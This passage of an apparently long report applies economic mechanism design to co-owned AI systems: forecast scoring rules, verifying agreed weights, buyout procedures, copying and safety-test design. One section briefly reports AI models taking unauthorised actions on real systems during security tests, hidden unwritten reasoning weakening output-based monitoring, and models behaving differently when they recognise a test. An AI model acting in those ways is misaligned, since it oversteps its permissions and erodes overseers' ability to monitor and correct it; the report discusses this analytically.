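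With b = 0.5 and equal weights, each owner then loses an average of 0.078 per district. The loss was 0.146 when Bob gave advice about one reserve at a time and 0.063 with the sliding charge, so ranking achieves most of the charge's reduction in loss without using money. But Bob has to know all ten values before the system acts on any of them.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

If the outcome becomes known later, Alice can pay Bob according to how well he predicted it. A scoring rule sets the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if an honest forecast earns the highest expected payment. One proper rule pays 1 minus the squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Bob thinks a blackout is 70 per cent likely, he expects a payment of 0.79 if he reports 0.7, but 0.75 if he exaggerates and reports 0.9.

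The reward could be a small amount of weight, but the rule must then be proper in weight, meaning that an owner maximizes his expected weight by reporting honestly. Critch's shifting weights don't meet this condition if Bob only wants as much weight as he can get. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.05, and Alice puts the chance of a blackout at 50 per cent while Bob puts it at 70. If Bob reports honestly, his expected weight once the outcome is known is 0.057. If he claims to be certain of a blackout, it is 0.067, even though he believes he has a 30 per cent chance of losing all his weight.

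A more basic problem arises when the forecast affects the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A principal chooses between two actions. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome of the chosen action. If he is honest, the principal picks the first action and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If he says that the first action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the principal picks the second and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56. Lying helps him because the second action, though worse, is easier to predict, and his forecast for the first is never tested.

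Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single expert. One fix is for the principal to take the worse-looking action occasionally, with a known probability, and raise the payment for forecasts about it to offset how rarely it is taken. This works in theory, but few owners would release a version of their system they expected to fail just to check a forecast.

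In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert so that he honestly recommends an action and forecasts its result, given that the principal will follow the recommendation. Hudson summarises their answer as paying the expert in proportion to the principal's resulting utility. If Alice values success at 1 and gives Bob a tenth of it, he expects 0.05 from recommending the first action and 0.025 from recommending the second, so he recommends the first.

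A co-owner usually has his own stake in the decision. If the second action brings Bob a private benefit of 0.04, a tenth of Alice's gain is too little, and she would have to offer more than 16 per cent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with such a stake. The payment has to offset what the expert would gain by steering the decision, as the sliding charge did for the electricity companies, so Alice needs to know roughly what his interests are. She also has to quantify her own interests, which is difficult for many of the things people want from an AI system.

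Hudson's own repair avoids that step by using two forecasters, each of whose reward is their own score minus the other's. The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster makes the first action look worse than it is, the other can tell the truth, get that action chosen and score higher. Moving the principal to a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. The proof assumes that both know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two of Bob's engineers might know the probabilities, but they would also share his interest in the result.

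Honest forecasts can still mislead if Alice asks about the wrong outcomes. In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), an action exceeds its target, meets it, fails slightly or fails badly:

| Action | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Second | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

If Alice asks only whether each action will succeed, she is told that the first has a 70 per cent chance and the second a 75 per cent chance. She may choose the second without learning that it is four times as likely to fail badly. She may never find out, because she sees the result of only one action.

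### What the theory of AI agents assumes about promises

In Tian's framework, revised in October 2026, the agent's private information can change over many periods and some of its actions stay hidden. Tian proves that the designer can achieve every attainable outcome using a mechanism in which the agent reports truthfully and then follows its instructions. The designer has to check both steps together, because an agent can combine a false report with a hidden action that exploits it.

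Better monitoring never reduces what the designer can achieve, but publishing all the findings can weaken the incentives for good behaviour. When several agents have related information, the designer can also check their reports against one another. Strong enough penalties can eliminate false reports when there are only a few possible types of agent and each type predicts the others' reports differently. Penalties are less effective against small exaggerations on a continuous scale. If Bob overstates t by 0.01, his gain is roughly proportional to 0.01, while a smooth penalty based on squared error is proportional to only 0.0001.

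Tian's results depend on the designer committing at the outset to rules for the whole relationship. The designer can also enforce limits on what the agent may do and offer rewards. Alice and Bob have no such designer, so the results help them decide which promises to make but don't explain why an owner who promised to give up future control would do so.

### Verifying that the system applies the agreed weights

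Suppose Alice promises to cut her weight from 0.5 to 0.4, which raises Bob's to 0.6. In the electricity system, this could mean changing one number in a formula that both owners can read. But the system may also rely on a trained model to estimate each owner's losses. If the model understates Bob's losses by a third, his weight of 0.6 has the effect of 0.4, and the two owners count equally again even though the formula shows the new weights. An auditor therefore has to check the estimates as well as the formula.

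Detecting such a failure from outcomes takes many decisions. With b = 0.5, the promised change raises the reserve by only 0.05. Suppose the reserve also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would then need about 100 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the system still used the old weights. With b = 0.2, the auditor would need about 620.

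The problem is harder if the weights exist only as dispositions that the owners have trained into a language model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the concerns behind the current work of a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how models work internally. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", Lindsey writes, and efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may also become a less reliable check, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

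Some failures so far have been serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) discusses four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately removed some safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames its own operational security. But it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

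Training can work well when developers can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on a test the agents had not trained against and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

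None of these studies tried to train a numerical weight into a model, so there is little reason to believe that training alone would reliably move one from 0.5 to 0.4. The work by Chen and colleagues suggests an approach in which the owners agree on a large set of test cases before they trade, including pairs that differ only in which owner has which interest, and repeat the tests after every update. A model might still behave differently when it recognises a test. It is safer to keep the weights in a separate formula where possible, and to use trained models only to supply its inputs.

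A co-owner will do less in return for a promised change in weights if he doubts it will take effect. In the earlier example, Bob's meters cost him 0.1 and save him 0.083, so he will install them only if the promised change is worth at least 0.017 to him. A guaranteed cut in Alice's weight to 0.4 is worth 0.0225, so he would install them. If he thinks the cut has only an even chance of taking effect, it is worth 0.011 and he would not.

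### Holding the losing owner to the bargain

Even a correctly applied weight can be temporary. The simulated loser in the FrozenLake experiment had reason to leave, and a real loser could retrain, copy or switch off the system. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) considers organisations that no outside party can hold to their contracts. These organisations' agreements must either execute automatically or be relational, meaning the parties keep them because they value the relationship.

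Suppose b = 0.5 and Bob shows Alice a checkable reading every day in return for her accepting the lower weight. Alice loses 0.09 a day if she keeps her promise. If she restores her old weight after seeing today's reading, she loses only 0.0625 today, but Bob stops sharing and she loses 0.146 a day from then on. Keeping the promise is better for her as long as she counts each day at least a third as heavily as the day before.

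Bob's steady supply of information can support Alice's promise of control because he has something new to withhold every day. If he had instead sold a single dataset, Alice could restore her weight and lose nothing once the system had learned all it needed from the data.

Copying would break the promise even with a steady supply. If Alice copied the system and ran it alone without Bob's readings, she would lose 0.083 a day, which is less than the 0.09 she loses by staying. A copy also saves her the cost of building a system, which may have been her main reason to share one. So the owners should prevent copying before anyone gives up control. They could have an outside host run the only complete version and split the encryption key so neither owner can load or change the model alone. The host could also compare the running version with a digital fingerprint of the version both owners approved.

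The power to switch the system off needs different treatment. If stopping it required both owners' consent, one of them could keep a dangerous system running, but if either could stop it indefinitely, an owner who lost a decision could keep the system off until the other gave in. A reasonable compromise would let either owner pause the system at once. An independent engineer would then decide within a fixed time whether to restart it, and the weights would stay unchanged throughout.

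Owners who can use money could add a deposit that Alice forfeits if she breaks the agreement. If she values each day 0.99 times as much as the day before, avoiding a loss of 0.0275 a day forever is worth 2.75 to her. The deposit must exceed that amount, which is about a month of her ordinary losses. Deposits are less useful between states, which have broken such promises when no court could enforce them.

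Alice and Bob could also trade in instalments. If Alice gives up 0.01 of weight for each batch of data, she loses only 0.0025 a day from the first concession, so she has little to gain by reversing it, and Bob can withhold the next batch if she does. After the last batch, Bob has nothing left to withhold and Alice has given up the full 0.1, so the deposit has to stay in place after the exchange.

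## Buying a co-owner out

Once Alice or Bob takes the whole system and compensates the other, which economists call partnership dissolution, they no longer need to police promises about future control. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) reports that one partner bought out the other in 32 per cent of a sample of 193 American joint ventures between 1985 and 2000.

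Whether a buyout helps depends on which owner takes over. A takeover by Bob cuts the owners' combined loss from 0.29 to 0.25 when b = 0.5, Alice can't check Bob's information, and one reserve must still serve both companies' customers. Under the same conditions, a takeover by Alice raises the loss to 0.42, because she has to guess t and has no reason to consider Bob's customers.

The owners could see this at once if they knew each other's losses. Usually, each knows only its own value for the whole system and has a reason to misstate it, since a buyer gains by understating its value and a seller by overstating it. Suppose that each owner's value for the whole system, v, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that the two values are independent, and that each owner knows only its own.

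### Why a sole owner can't always sell efficiently

If Bob owns the whole system, Alice wants to buy it, and either of them might value it more, then no voluntary and incentive-compatible procedure can guarantee an efficient sale without an outside subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983.

Getting both owners to report their values honestly takes more money than the sale creates. If Alice's report affected the price she paid, she would understate her value. If the price equals Bob's value, she will report honestly and buy exactly when she should. By the same reasoning, Bob will report honestly if he receives Alice's value. Each of them then receives an amount equal to the whole gain from the sale. An efficient sale creates an average gain of 1/6, but they need 2/6 between them, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

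Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when Alice's value exceeds Bob's by at least 1/4. This captures 84 per cent of the possible gain, but Bob often keeps the system when Alice would make better use of it.

### How joint ownership helps

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that this result need not hold when each owner starts with a share. A sole owner knows that he can only sell, so he is tempted to overstate what the system is worth to him. A joint owner doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling, so her temptation to understate her value as a buyer partly offsets her temptation to overstate it as a seller. If she overstates it, she may have to buy the system for more than it is worth to her, and if she understates it, she may have to sell too cheaply.

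With two owners, an efficient procedure gives the system to an owner with value v whenever the other's value is lower, which happens with probability v. For an owner to do best by reporting v honestly, their expected payoff must rise with v at a rate equal to that probability, so it must equal v²/2 plus a constant.

An owner with share r can instead keep that share, which is worth rv. The owner who is hardest to satisfy is the one for whom v²/2 − rv is smallest, which happens at v = r. This owner's chance of getting the system equals the share it already has, so on average it expects neither to buy nor to sell. It will take part only if its payoff is at least r², which means that the constant must be at least r²/2. Averaged over all values of v, each owner therefore needs at least

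1/6 + r²/2

The system is worth 2/3 on average to whichever owner values it more, so the two owners' needs must not add up to more than that:

1/3 + (r₁² + r₂²)/2 ≤ 2/3

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

Since the shares sum to one, each must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. Equal shares leave a surplus of 1/12. If one owner holds everything, there is a shortfall of 1/6, the subsidy Alice and Bob needed for their sale.

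Cramton and colleagues prove that when owners' values come independently from the same continuous distribution, equal shares always allow efficient dissolution and sole ownership never does, however many owners there are. Two owners can dissolve efficiently under any such distribution if neither holds more than three-quarters, a bound that *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) takes from earlier work. Larger groups can dissolve efficiently from a wider range of ownership splits. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 58 per cent of possible splits allow efficient dissolution with two owners, 93 per cent with four and 99 per cent with six.

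### Bidding for the system

Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that dissolves any partnership that can be dissolved efficiently. With two owners, each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the system and pays the other the difference between the bids. If the owners' values are evenly spread, an owner who values the system at v does best to bid v²/2. The owner who values the system more therefore always bids more and gets it.

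The bids ignore ownership shares, so an owner with a large share needs compensation before the bidding. In this example, the minority owner pays the majority owner a quarter of the difference between their shares. If Alice holds 70 per cent and Bob holds 30, he pays her 0.1.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold equal shares, and Alice values the system at 0.9 and Bob at 0.8. They bid 0.405 and 0.32, so Alice gets the system for 0.085, while Bob gives up a half share worth 0.40 to him. Bob was willing to take part because, knowing only his own value, he expected an average payoff of 0.49. Once he sees the bids, he would like to withdraw. The participation constraint holds before the bidding but not after, so the owners need a contract that binds them to the result.

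An ordinary auction produces smaller regrets. The owners submit sealed bids, and the winner pays the other owner half the winning bid. Each owner's best bid is two-thirds of v, so Alice bids 0.60 and pays 0.30. This auction works for equal shares whatever the distribution of values. With evenly spread values, it fails if one of two owners holds more than 57.7 per cent, because it treats both as if they held half. It seems the better choice for owners with nearly equal shares because it is familiar and, according to Cramton and colleagues, less vulnerable to collusion.

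### The shotgun clause

Lawyers usually recommend a shotgun clause, also called a buy-sell clause or Texas shootout. One owner names a price for the whole system, and the other must either buy the first owner's share or sell their own at that valuation. This gives the first owner a reason to name a fair price, since the other will buy if it is too low and sell if it is too high.

However, the owner who names the price has a reason to shade it. With equal shares, a proposer who values the system at v and names p either buys the other half for p/2 or sells for p/2. The partner sells when its own value is below p, which has probability p when values are evenly spread. The proposer's expected payoff is

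(v − p)p + p/2

The proposer's expected payoff is largest at p = v/2 + 1/4, where p is the price they name and v is their value for the system. Owners with a high value expect to buy, so they name a price below their value, while owners with a low value expect to sell and name a price above it. For example, if Alice values the system at 0.9, she names 0.7. If Bob values it at 0.8, he buys her out at that price, even though she values the system more.

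If Bob had proposed, he would have named 0.65 and Alice would have bought, which would have been efficient. R. Preston McAfee showed in 1992 that the clause can fail when both owners' values are above the median or both are below it. In either case, the owner whose value is closer to the median should propose.

De Frutos and Kittsteiner prove that the owners can find the right proposer by bidding for the right to choose. Owners with extreme values bid most, because they gain most from a price set near the middle. The owner closer to the median drops out first, receives a payment equal to the bid at which it dropped out, and names the price. It then knows that the other's value is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it names its true value, having no reason to go above or below it. In the example, Bob drops out at about 0.09 and names 0.8, and Alice buys. The table compares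 the procedures for equal shares and values of 0.9 and 0.8.

| Procedure | Who gets the system | What the other owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding game | Alice | 0.085 |
| Auction, winner pays half the winning bid | Alice | 0.30 |
| Shotgun clause, Alice proposes | Bob | 0.35 |
| Shotgun clause, Bob proposes | Alice | 0.325 |
| Shotgun clause after bidding for the right to choose | Alice | 0.49 |

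The simple shotgun clause does less harm than this example suggests. If a coin toss picks the proposer, the system goes to the owner who values it less one time in eight, mostly when the two value it about equally. The owners still get about 94 per cent of the gain from efficient dissolution.

A bigger practical problem is that the clause usually doesn't say who should propose. Each owner would rather choose than propose, so both may wait while the deadlock continues. Two partners in Ontario went to court over who had to go first. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found in theory and in experiments that leaving this open leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes. The cable companies Telewest and Comcast UK, which each owned half of a London franchise, avoided the problem by agreeing in 1998 that Comcast's side would name a price by a fixed date.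 It named about £428 million in 1999, and Telewest chose to buy.

### What people do with these procedures

The shotgun clause has done better in the laboratory than theory predicts. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) compared it with an auction in which the winner pays half the winning bid. Many participants named their true values, especially under the clause, so it did slightly better than the auction at getting the asset to the owner who valued it most.

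This honesty may come from caution. In *The Texas shoot-out under Knightian uncertainty*, Bauch and Riedel (2024) consider proposers who can't assign probabilities to the partner's value and dislike that uncertainty. Proposers whose own values lie in a middle range do best to state them truthfully.

The ranking changed in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, where nobody knew how likely each possible value of the asset was. In this experiment, the same participants tried free bargaining, a shootout and an auction. The auction was the most efficient, and free bargaining failed surprisingly often. Owners can rarely estimate the worth of a new AI system with confidence, so this experiment is probably the closer comparison, which is a reason to prefer the auction.

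Both experiments required participants to use a given procedure, but in real contracts the shotgun clause is usually optional, and owners seem to avoid it. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) cites a survey of American real-estate investment trusts. All 33 respondents included such clauses in their agreements, but 82 per cent said they rarely or never used them. Deadlocks may have been rare, but Brooks and colleagues offer another explanation.

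Suppose the system is worth nothing while the owners quarrel and 2 under a sole owner. If Alice uses the clause, the best price she can name is 1 for each half, which divides the gain equally. If she makes a final offer to buy Bob's half for a penny, he does better to accept than to stay in the deadlock. The clause protects Bob by ruling out the deadlock, so Alice prefers an ordinary offer, which leaves him in the deadlock if he refuses.

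The brewer Carlsberg may have reasoned this way. It owned a Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle under an agreement with a shootout clause. Carlsberg joined Heineken in an offer for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle instead of naming a price under the clause. The venture's chairman, a Scottish & Newcastle executive, said Carlsberg hoped to get the business "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle claimed a breach of the agreement, and the sale took months of costly negotiation.

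Brooks and colleagues tested the idea with 116 students. Each pair jointly owned an asset worth either 150 or 400, which would be worth 100 more under one owner. One player in each pair could offer to buy, offer to sell, or use the clause. When both players knew the asset's value, more than 90 per cent of offers did not use the clause, and 15 per cent of pairs failed to agree. When the player making the offer didn't know the value, 84 per cent of offers did not use it. In that case, if the asset was worth 400, 51 per cent of pairs failed to agree, mostly because the player offered too little for a half share.

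This evidence supports making the procedure compulsory once either owner declares a deadlock. But an owner could then force a sale when the partnership was still worth keeping, and calling for a sale also reveals something about what that owner knows. *Speculative partnership dissolution with auctions* shows that ordinary auctions fail in this situation, even with equal shares, and that a right of veto doesn't help. A suitable minimum bid restores efficiency.

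### When one owner's knowledge matters to both

The calculations so far assume that Bob's knowledge affects only what the system is worth to Bob, but often it will affect what the system is worth to Alice too. If his engineers know that the system fails on rare but important cases, it is worth less to whoever owns it. Each bidder then also has to allow for what the other's bid reveals.

Suppose each owner has a private signal between 0 and 1, and values the system at its own signal plus c times the other's. The condition for efficient dissolution becomes

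r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3 − c/3

The common part of the value makes dissolution harder because an owner wins when the other's signal is low, which is evidence that the system is worth less. The common part adds c/2 on average to the value of the shares the owners give up, but only c/3 to what the winner gets.

| Weight on the other owner's signal (c) | Shares that allow efficient dissolution |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
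| 0 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | Exactly 0.50 |
| Above 0.5 | None |

These figures illustrate a general result from Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (1999). *Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* shows that efficient trade is harder when good news for one owner is also good news for the other, and easier when it is bad news for the other, as it might be if both wanted the system to win the same customers. It also shows that in some settings, even a tiny common component in the owners' valuations rules out efficient dissolution, however the shares are divided.

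Critch's problem is more lopsided, because only one co-owner has the information. Suppose the system is worth w to Bob and 1.5w to Alice, where w is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Alice knows this, but only Bob knows w. The system is worth more to her than to him, so a sale could benefit both. But if she offers Bob a price of p for the whole system, or the same rate for his share, he accepts only when w is below p. The system is then worth an average of 0.75p to her, so she loses money on average at any price. This is George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which buyers of used cars fear that only bad cars are for sale.

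Jehiel and Pauzner (2004), in *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, study partners such as an inventor and an investment fund, where only the inventor knows how well the project is going. In a wide class of cases, no division of shares allows a fully efficient sale, and the best result comes from starting with a single owner. Even a subsidy can't help if Alice would be the better owner of a good system and Bob the better owner of a bad one, because any terms that would persuade Bob to sell a system he knew was good would also persuade him to sell a bad one.

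Jehiel and Pauzner recommend trading early. Before Bob learns w, a half share is worth 0.25 to him and 0.375 to Alice, so both gain from a trade at any price in between. As with the sale of Bob's meter readings, the owners should agree before he has private information. A good time to trade might be before the first serious tests of a new version, if only Bob's engineers will see the results.

If they miss that moment, Bob should name the price. In an example from de Frutos and Kittsteiner, Bob's value v lies between 0 and 1 and Alice's is 1/3 + v/3. If they hold equal shares, a shotgun clause works well when Bob proposes. He names 0.4 if his value is below 0.4 and 0.6 if it is above 0.6, so Alice can tell from the price who should own the system, but not his exact value. If his value is between 0.4 and 0.6, he names Alice's value, and she buys or sells with equal probability. The system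 is then worth an average of 0.580 to its new owner, compared with 0.583 if it always went to whoever valued it more and 0.5 if they tossed a coin. No voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better. If Alice had to name the price, she would buy mostly when the system was poor and sell mostly when it was good, so she would prefer to let a court decide.

### When one owner runs the system

One company may run a co-owned AI system day to day while the other only takes its share of the proceeds. *Efficient Dissolution of Partnerships and the Structure of Control* proves that if one of two partners has complete control, no voluntary and incentive-compatible procedure can dissolve the partnership efficiently, whatever their shares.

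The evenly spread values used earlier show why. Suppose Bob runs the system, so until the buyout it is worth to the partnership whatever it is worth to him. Under shared control, Alice would sell her half cheaply if she could make little use of the system herself. With Bob in charge, her half pays her an average of 0.25 even if she could make no use of the system, so she demands at least that much. With equal shares, the owners together need an average of 0.708 to take part and report their values honestly, but the system is worth an average of only 0.667 to whichever owner values it more. Every other division of shares makes the gap larger.

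This is a serious concern for AI partnerships, where one owner will often be a developer that operates the system. The result rules out perfect efficiency, but a buyout can still be useful, since the gap in this example is only 0.042. An owner who plans to hand over daily control should settle the terms of a later buyout before doing so.

Letting one owner make all the offers creates a similar problem. Thereze and Vaidya consider a designer who can restrict the offers that one partner makes to the other but can't act as a go-between. They prove that no partnership can then be dissolved efficiently, whatever the division of shares or distribution of values.

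With equal shares and evenly spread values, an efficient rule would have to give Bob different prices for selling his half and buying Alice's. If Alice's value is 0.9, she must offer to buy his half for 0.495 or sell hers for 0.405. Bob then buys exactly when his value exceeds hers, as efficiency requires. But Alice ends up with 0.405 whichever he chooses, less than the 0.45 her half is already worth to her, so she won't make the offer.

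The owners should therefore have a neutral administrator collect sealed bids from both. The result also doesn't apply if the owners bid for the right to choose, because both bid before either makes an offer. If no administrator is available and the owners hold equal shares, Thereze and Vaidya find that the owner whose valuation is harder to predict should make the offers, and that separate buying and selling prices can improve on the single price of a shotgun clause.

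### Cash and the choice of initial shares

An owner may value the system most and still be unable to pay for it. Suppose Alice values the system at 0.9 but has only 0.2 in cash. In the auction where the winner pays half the winning bid, she can bid at most 0.4. If Bob bids as before, he outbids her whenever his value is above 0.6. Young AI companies with rich partners could easily face this problem.

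*Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents* (Pommey, 2021) finds that efficient dissolution is more likely to be possible when owners with little cash start with larger shares. They then have less to buy, and their richer partners can afford to compensate them if they sell. A shotgun clause can be particularly unfair to an owner with little cash, because a rich partner can name a low price when it knows that the other can't afford to buy.

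The choice of initial shares also depends on who is likely to want the system later. *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) compares ownership structures by how well they allow for later reallocation, with some weight on the revenue that the organiser of the sale collects. If the owners' values come from the same distribution, equal shares are always among the best choices, even when one owner's information also bears on the other's value. If the distributions differ, unequal shares are usually better, and sole ownership can be best when revenue matters enough.

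Equal shares are therefore a sensible default for two owners who will each learn privately what the system is worth to them. If only one of them will learn anything, Jehiel and Pauzner's result is more relevant, and an early sale to one owner is often better.

Loertscher and Wasser also describe a simple procedure for two equal owners with the same prospects. Each owner reports "buy", "sell" or "hold". If the reports differ, they trade at prices fixed in advance. If both report "buy" or both report "sell", they hold an auction. If both report "hold", ownership stays the same. This suits owners who don't want to force a sale when neither is keen on one.

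### When both can leave with a copy

A buyout makes sense for a house or a factory because only one owner can have it. An AI system may be different, because its owners can easily copy the files that contain the trained model. Cramton and colleagues assume that the owners' final shares sum to one, and that each owner cares only about its own share and the money it pays or receives. Copying violates the first assumption, since each owner can have the whole system. It also violates the second if a copy is worth less to an owner when a rival has one too.

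Suppose each copy loses a fraction d of its value when the other owner also has one. If the owners' values are 0.9 and 0.8, the copies are together worth 1.7(1 − d), compared with 0.9 for a buyout, so copying is better if d is below about 0.47. Copying also needs no bids, so neither owner can gain by misstating its value. Each owner prefers a copy to a half share of the original if d is below one half.

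If d is 0.6, Alice's copy is worth only 0.36 and Bob's 0.32. Alice would gain 0.54 from having the only version, and Bob would lose 0.32 by giving up his copy, so they can agree on any price in between. But she is paying for exclusivity, which would lose most of its value if Bob kept a secret copy, and she can't easily confirm that he has deleted every file. Unless an outside host has held the only complete version from the start, she should pay him much less, or pay in instalments that stop if his copy appears.

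The ability to copy also changes who has bargaining power. When d is at least one half, the right to leave with a copy works like an ownership share of 1 − d for each owner, whatever the contract says, so an owner with a 5 per cent stake and a copy is in as strong a position as the one with 95 per cent. At d = 0.6, each has the equivalent of a 40 per cent share, and the squares of these shares add up to 0.32. This is well below two-thirds, so efficient bidding for exclusivity is still possible if the owners can verify deletion.

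For the electricity companies, copying the AI system could remove the need to trade control. If each company can set a reserve for its own customers, Bob gets what he wants from his copy. Alice loses 0.083 from guessing t, but her reserve no longer affects Bob's customers, so he has no reason to exaggerate. He could sell her his readings for a small sum, and neither would have to compromise. But if the companies share a network that needs a single reserve, they still have to make one decision, however many copies they have.

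Even when the model is easy to copy, the owners can't duplicate the computing hardware, the engineers or a flow of new data, and a copied model may soon be out of date. They could each take a copy of the model and hold an auction for the rest.

Copying the system is least suitable when the owners shared it mainly for safety. Critch's two nations share a system to avoid a race, and if each left with a copy, each would have what it needed to start one. A race would also endanger people who had no part in the agreement, so a split that suited both owners could still be bad. Such owners should rule out copies in the original contract and agree in advance on how one of them could buy sole ownership of the system.

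## Deciding how much to reveal

Owners who keep sharing a system have to decide how much each of them should learn. Economists call this choice information design when the parties make it before anyone knows the facts. The timing matters because once Bob has seen the facts, what he chooses to show depends on what he saw, and Alice has to guess his reasons. If he commits to a disclosure rule beforehand, she only has to work out what each report means under that rule.

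### A safety test that Bob designs

Suppose Bob wants the shared system to deploy a new feature whether or not it is safe. Both owners put the chance that it is safe at 0.3, and the system deploys a feature only if that probability is at least 0.5. Bob can design a safety test, but he has to fix the design in advance and can't hide the result.

With a perfect test, the system would deploy such features 30 per cent of the time. Bob does better with a less accurate test that passes every safe feature and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 features, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A feature that passes is safe with probability 0.5, so the system deploys it. Bob gets 60 features deployed instead of 30, even though the system knows how he designed the test and reasons correctly about it.

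Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, used these numbers for a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and a judge who knows the prosecutor wants a conviction. They prove that the only limit probability places on the prosecutor is that the judge's possible posteriors must average to the prior. Bob's test meets this condition because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Under his best test, a pass is just convincing enough to persuade Alice, and a failure proves that the feature is unsafe. Alice should therefore be suspicious of a test that never fails a safe feature but passes many unsafe ones.

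Bob's test doesn't help Alice if she minds both kinds of mistake equally. She would be right about 70 of every 100 features if she refused them all, and she is right about 70 with the test. She can change this by raising the system's threshold for deployment. At a threshold of 0.75, a pass is convincing only if the test lets through no more than 10 of the 70 unsafe features, so Bob has to design a better test. For any threshold c above 0.3, the system deploys a fraction 0.3/c of the features.

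| Threshold for deployment | Features deployed, out of 100 | Unsafe features deployed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 97 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if Alice can commit as firmly as Bob, she could have the system refuse any feature that is still in any doubt. Bob would then have to reveal everything.

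Real tests are imperfect, so a threshold can be too strict. If the best available test wrongly passes one in 20 unsafe features, a pass raises the probability of safety only to about 0.896, and a threshold of 0.9 would block every feature. The rule also has to be hard to relax. If a feature's probability of safety reached 0.6, Alice would rather deploy it than refuse it, and if Bob expects her to make exceptions, he will go back to the weaker test. Bob loses deployments when the threshold rises, so he may want some weight elsewhere in return for agreeing to a higher threshold.

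A spot check by Alice is a weaker remedy. Suppose her check catches half of the unsafe features that pass Bob's test. If Bob hasn't adjusted his test to account for the check, she catches 15 of the 30 and is right 85 times in 100. But if he knows about the check in advance, he can loosen his test until 60 unsafe features pass. Alice then catches 30, and the system deploys 60 features, the same number as without her check, half of them unsafe.

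### Why strictness works here and not with advice

Alice often learned more by giving up weight when she couldn't check Bob's reports, but here she learns more by demanding more. This is because Bob now commits to a test before seeing the facts, instead of choosing what to say after seeing them. Without that commitment, he would call every feature safe, so his reports would carry no information and the system would deploy nothing at either threshold.

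Advice conveys more when the two sides want similar things, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under commitment, closer interests can reduce disclosure. For example, if Alice became willing to deploy at 0.3, Bob would get what he wanted without testing anything.

In the electricity companies' case, suppose Bob commits, before his meters start running, to how precisely they will report t to the system. His average loss is then the error left in the system's estimate of t plus a fixed amount for the compromise, so he does best to reveal t exactly. This holds even at b = 0.5 and equal weights, where his advice conveyed nothing without commitment.

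Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician shows when this fails. In the electricity companies' version, with Alice deciding alone, Bob would reveal everything if his ideal reserve rose more than half as fast as hers when t rose, and nothing if it rose less than half as fast. His choice depends on whether they agree on how strongly to respond to the facts, and a constant gap between their ideals doesn't change it.

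Medical researchers make this kind of commitment in practice. Major journals require them to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and drug companies submit trial designs to the American regulator in advance. Co-owners could likewise register each test plan and have the equipment send its results straight to the system. Bob could keep the right to withhold results, provided Alice knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he shows her. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes are then the same as if he had to disclose everything, because she will treat a withheld result as bad news.

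Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm that reads it can't tell which. Suppose a laboratory runs Bob's test honestly with some probability and otherwise lets him write the result, and he always writes a pass. At a threshold of 0.5, no more than three in seven unsafe features may pass, so the laboratory must be honest at least 57 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold of 0.75 requires a more independent laboratory, one that is honest at least 86 per cent of the time. If the laboratory is honest less often than that, a pass isn't credible enough to meet the threshold and the system deploys nothing.

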